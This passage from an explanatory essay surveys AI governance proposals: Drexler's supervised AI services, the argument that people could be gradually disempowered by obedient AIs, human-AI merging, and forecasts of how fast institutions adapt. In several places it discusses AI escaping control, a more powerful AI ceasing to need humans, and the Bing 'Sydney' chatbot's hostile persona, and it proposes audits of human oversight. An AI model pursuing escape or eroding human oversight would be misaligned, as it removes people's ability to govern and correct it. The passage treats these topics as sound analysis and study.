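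This would be human governance in the full sense, since people would make the decisions and the services would have no aims that conflicted with theirs. Turchin and colleagues consider it one of the safer approaches to extend to the whole world, partly because the services could help detect rogue AIs. But they cite an objection by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act for itself. A project with 100 decisions takes more than three months if each one waits a day for a person's approval, while an agent that makes the decisions itself might finish in an afternoon.

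AI companies have since moved in the direction Branwen expected and sell their leading models as agents that can work for hours without supervision. Drexler's design may still be safer, but someone would have to stop people from connecting the services into an agent, and anyone who secretly connected them would gain an advantage. Governments might use his design only for a few dangerous activities, such as designing viruses, where greater safety is worth a three-month delay.

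### How obedient AIs could leave people powerless

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose nearly all their influence by delegating to AIs in many small steps that each made sense at the time. They think this could happen even if researchers solved alignment, every AI faithfully did what its user asked, and no small group seized control.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people at all. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also by being necessary, because companies need workers and armies need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is more important than it looks, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

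**The economy.** In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. People's wages give others a reason to grow, ship and brew coffee for them. If AI did this work more cheaply, the money would go mainly to the AI's owners. A company that kept close human oversight of its AIs would be slower than rivals that did not. Suppose companies that let AIs make their decisions begin with 5 percent of a market and grow 20 percent a year relative to the others. They would have about two-thirds of the market after 20 years, even if most managers had disliked letting AIs decide.

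People might not feel poor while this happened. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60 to 10 percent, total wages would rise by two-thirds, but workers would have far less say over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. If land and energy prices tripled in the same example, total wages would buy only a little over half as much of either as before.

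**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers would tend to die out with them. An idea that AIs can pass to one another could survive even if it ruined the people who held it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out Sydney-like behaviour in other companies' AIs. This did little harm, but if people came to get most of their news, advice and companionship from AIs, they would have much less power to decide which ideas survived.

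**The state.** Governments educate people and give them rights partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state with an AI-run economy to oil-rich "rentier states", whose rulers can fund the government and buy the loyalty of important groups without taxing most citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to please voters. AI police would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance might stop a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but the winners might depend on AI to write the laws and even to explain them.

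These changes reinforce one another, so it is hard to use one institution to repair another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend for their living on a government that no longer depends on their work. The companies also have a strong reason to spend some of their profits on lobbying for lower taxes and fewer rules.

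All this could happen even if every AI obeyed orders. Government by humans would become government by AI without a handover that people could vote on. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

### How strong is the case for gradual disempowerment?

Some people think humans have already begun to lose the ability to govern themselves. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) calls Sam Altman's promise to keep people in control incoherent, because competition already punishes those who decline to use AI. A programmer who refuses may lose promotions, or even their job, to colleagues who work faster with it. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that organizations end up "giving more of oneself" to AI whatever their original goals. These pressures are real, but a programmer who has to use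 AI can still vote for a government that regulates employers, so this is not yet a loss of self-government.

Norway is also an exception to Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states. It earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it discovered the oil. Retired people are another encouraging example, since they do little paid work but have considerable political influence because they vote. Both examples suggest that votes and laws can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. The comparisons are imperfect, though, because Norway's police and civil servants are Norwegians, and pensioners live among younger people who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves.

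People with obedient AIs could also ask them for warnings. A citizen's AI might explain that a proposed law would weaken elections, and help millions of people organize against it. People would then be less likely to lose power without noticing. Warnings would help less in a race where everybody sees the danger but anyone who slowed down alone would fall behind, although AIs might help the competitors negotiate a common rule. For instance, a law requiring human approval for major decisions would not put any company at a disadvantage against others in the same country. Foreign companies could still gain from the delay unless their governments adopted the same rule.

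*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanism behind the argument and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that in such scenarios, AI keeps progressing while people steadily lose power. It is doubtful that both would happen if AI caused mass unemployment, because voters might demand limits on AI, and unrest could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity that progress depends on. But a strong backlash would have to come before governments could suppress it, and it might never come if people were growing richer.

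*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the danger as a chain of events in which companies adopt capable AI, and people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the AI was built, from managing how society adopts it and meeting people's material needs. Governments already have some experience with both, which makes the problem look more manageable than controlling a hostile superintelligence. But an income from the state would prevent poverty without restoring people's bargaining power. People might be better protected if they each owned shares in the AI companies and no government could take those shares away, though the law protecting the shares would still depend on the state.

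These replies show that gradual disempowerment is not inevitable. They depend mostly on people securing their rights while governments still need them, and on enough countries doing so that the remaining countries do not force those countries to give up. The replies are a possible answer to Mowshowitz, but closer to a list of requirements than a finished plan.

### Merging with the machines

People who fall behind more capable AIs might try to become more capable themselves. Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI, eventually by connecting their brains to computers. According to Goertzel, Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Altman wrote in 2017 that a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that most people would resist getting a brain chip for a while, as they did with smartphones,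 according to a news report shared by the Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of many such technologies. He said a colleague would get one first, and the advantages would then be "hard to compete with".

A merger would make the AI part of the person instead of a separate agent with its own aims. Turchin and colleagues point out that this would remove the problem of control only for that person. If someone with a greatly enhanced mind had bad intentions, everyone else would face much the same danger as from a misaligned AI. Phoenix's prediction also suggests that the choice might not be very free, since people would accept the chip to keep their jobs.

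Hugo de Garis thinks the human part of a merged human-AI mind would soon hardly matter. As Goertzel reports his argument, the known laws of physics would allow a grain of sand to compute many orders of magnitude more than the whole human race does now. A brain's computing power cannot grow in the same way. If the biological and artificial parts began with equal computing power and the artificial part doubled every year, the biological part would supply about a thousandth of the total after ten years and a millionth after twenty.

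A small part can still direct a much larger one. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, roughly 0.3 percent of the brain, and strongly influences when a person eats, sleeps and feels afraid. The biological part of a mind might likewise supply the wishes while the artificial part worked out how to fulfil them. But the hypothalamus evolved together with the rest of the brain, which cannot remove it, whereas a company could redesign the artificial part every year. Competition would then favour minds that did not wait for their slow biological part.

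Turchin and colleagues describe a related danger, taken from Bostrom, called the "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside a partly human system and no longer needs the humans. They think preventing this would require an AI police force, which brings back the original problem. De Garis's calculation shows that merged people could not keep control by contributing a large share of the thinking, though it does not prove that they would lose control.

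The technology may also come too late. A surgical implant needs years of trials, while METR estimates that the length of tasks AIs can complete doubles every few months. If superintelligence is only a few years away, very few people will have merged with AI by then, so merging could help people keep governing only if something else gave them time to do it.

### Will institutions have time to adapt?

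Forecasts of when AIs will far surpass people differ enormously. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, divides opinion roughly into two schools. One expects a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial revolution or the internet, in which AI does not yet replace everything people do. The other thinks an AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin holds his own views with only medium confidence and thinks anyone more certain about where things are going is "totally crazy".

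Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position closer to the first school. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. An AI might discover a drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They object both to people who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and to people who want to keep existing institutions exactly as they are. They want to use the time to reform those institutions, for instance by finding out whether computer simulations could safely replace some drug tests.

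Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories gained most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around electric motors. If AI also took four decades to spread, several generations of politicians could learn to govern it.

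Kapoor and colleagues also have some evidence that AI is still weak at work without clear answers. Their project CRUX asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This suggests that using AI to build better AI still depends on human judgment. The result is compatible with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because AI can greatly speed up research that people still direct. These are only the first results, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

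For protection, they would rely on a broad set of defences, and they consider resilience the most neglected. By resilience they mean a society's ability to withstand harm even when someone misuses AI or an AI escapes control. A country with good air filters and rapid vaccine production could survive some engineered diseases without watching every laboratory. Resilience reduces the need for a nanny, but it would work only against dangers that leave enough people and equipment to recover.

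Kapoor and colleagues' forecast gives more reason to doubt a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment, which could happen over decades. A slow change gives people time to respond, but they may also get used to it. AI is slowed partly by its need for agreement from people such as doctors, judges and regulators. Reforms that made institutions faster might remove some of these people, and with them a human check on AI. The most helpful reforms would speed up routine work but leave people the power to refuse.

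Competition could remove the obstacles too. A government at war might not wait years to approve a useful AI system, and a country with looser rules might attract companies from one with stricter rules. AI can also help organizations adopt it, whereas the electric motor could not help factory owners redesign their factories. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that many changes will be slower than AI companies expect, but some important ones may not be. An AI that broke into computer systems or designed weapons would need far fewer people to change their habits than one that reformed a hospital.

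### What would tell these forecasts apart?

The forecasts overlap, since people could lose influence slowly for years before superintelligence arrived, but their predictions differ somewhat.

| What to observe | Institutions set the pace | Superintelligence arrives within a few years | People gradually lose influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Experts may keep finding it inadequate for years | Experts soon judge it better than people's work | Could go either way |
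| Time from an invention to its wide use | Falls mainly where institutions reform | Falls sharply even without reforms | Falls as AIs replace the people who gave approval |
| Labour's share of national income | Changes slowly | Could collapse within a few years | Falls steadily, perhaps while wages rise |
| Officials' decisions on AI advice | They can still judge and reject it | They soon cannot follow it | They reject it less and less often |

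Tests of open-ended research may give the earliest warning, because an AI must be able to do such research before it can transform anything outside the laboratory. The case for a long transition would weaken if agents began to produce research that experts accepted, and companies then progressed much faster with the same number of chips. It would strengthen if several more generations of models failed these tests.

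Wages are a less reliable sign. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. The researchers therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately, along with how much AIs spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. They also suggest measuring how much of the most popular cultural material people still create. Governments could also track where their revenue comes from. Individual income and payroll taxes now provide more than 80 percent of the US government's revenue, so a large shift towards taxes on AI companies would mean it depended less on its citizens' work.

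It is harder to tell whether officials still make their own decisions. If a minister approves 99 percent of an AI's recommendations, the advice may be excellent, or the minister may have stopped thinking about it. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to some of the X-rays that security staff examine. Governments could plant serious errors in some of the AI's advice and count how many their officials caught before the advice took effect. If officials caught 45 out of 50 one year and 20 out of 50 a few years later, they would be losing control, even if the AI's real advice was better than ever.
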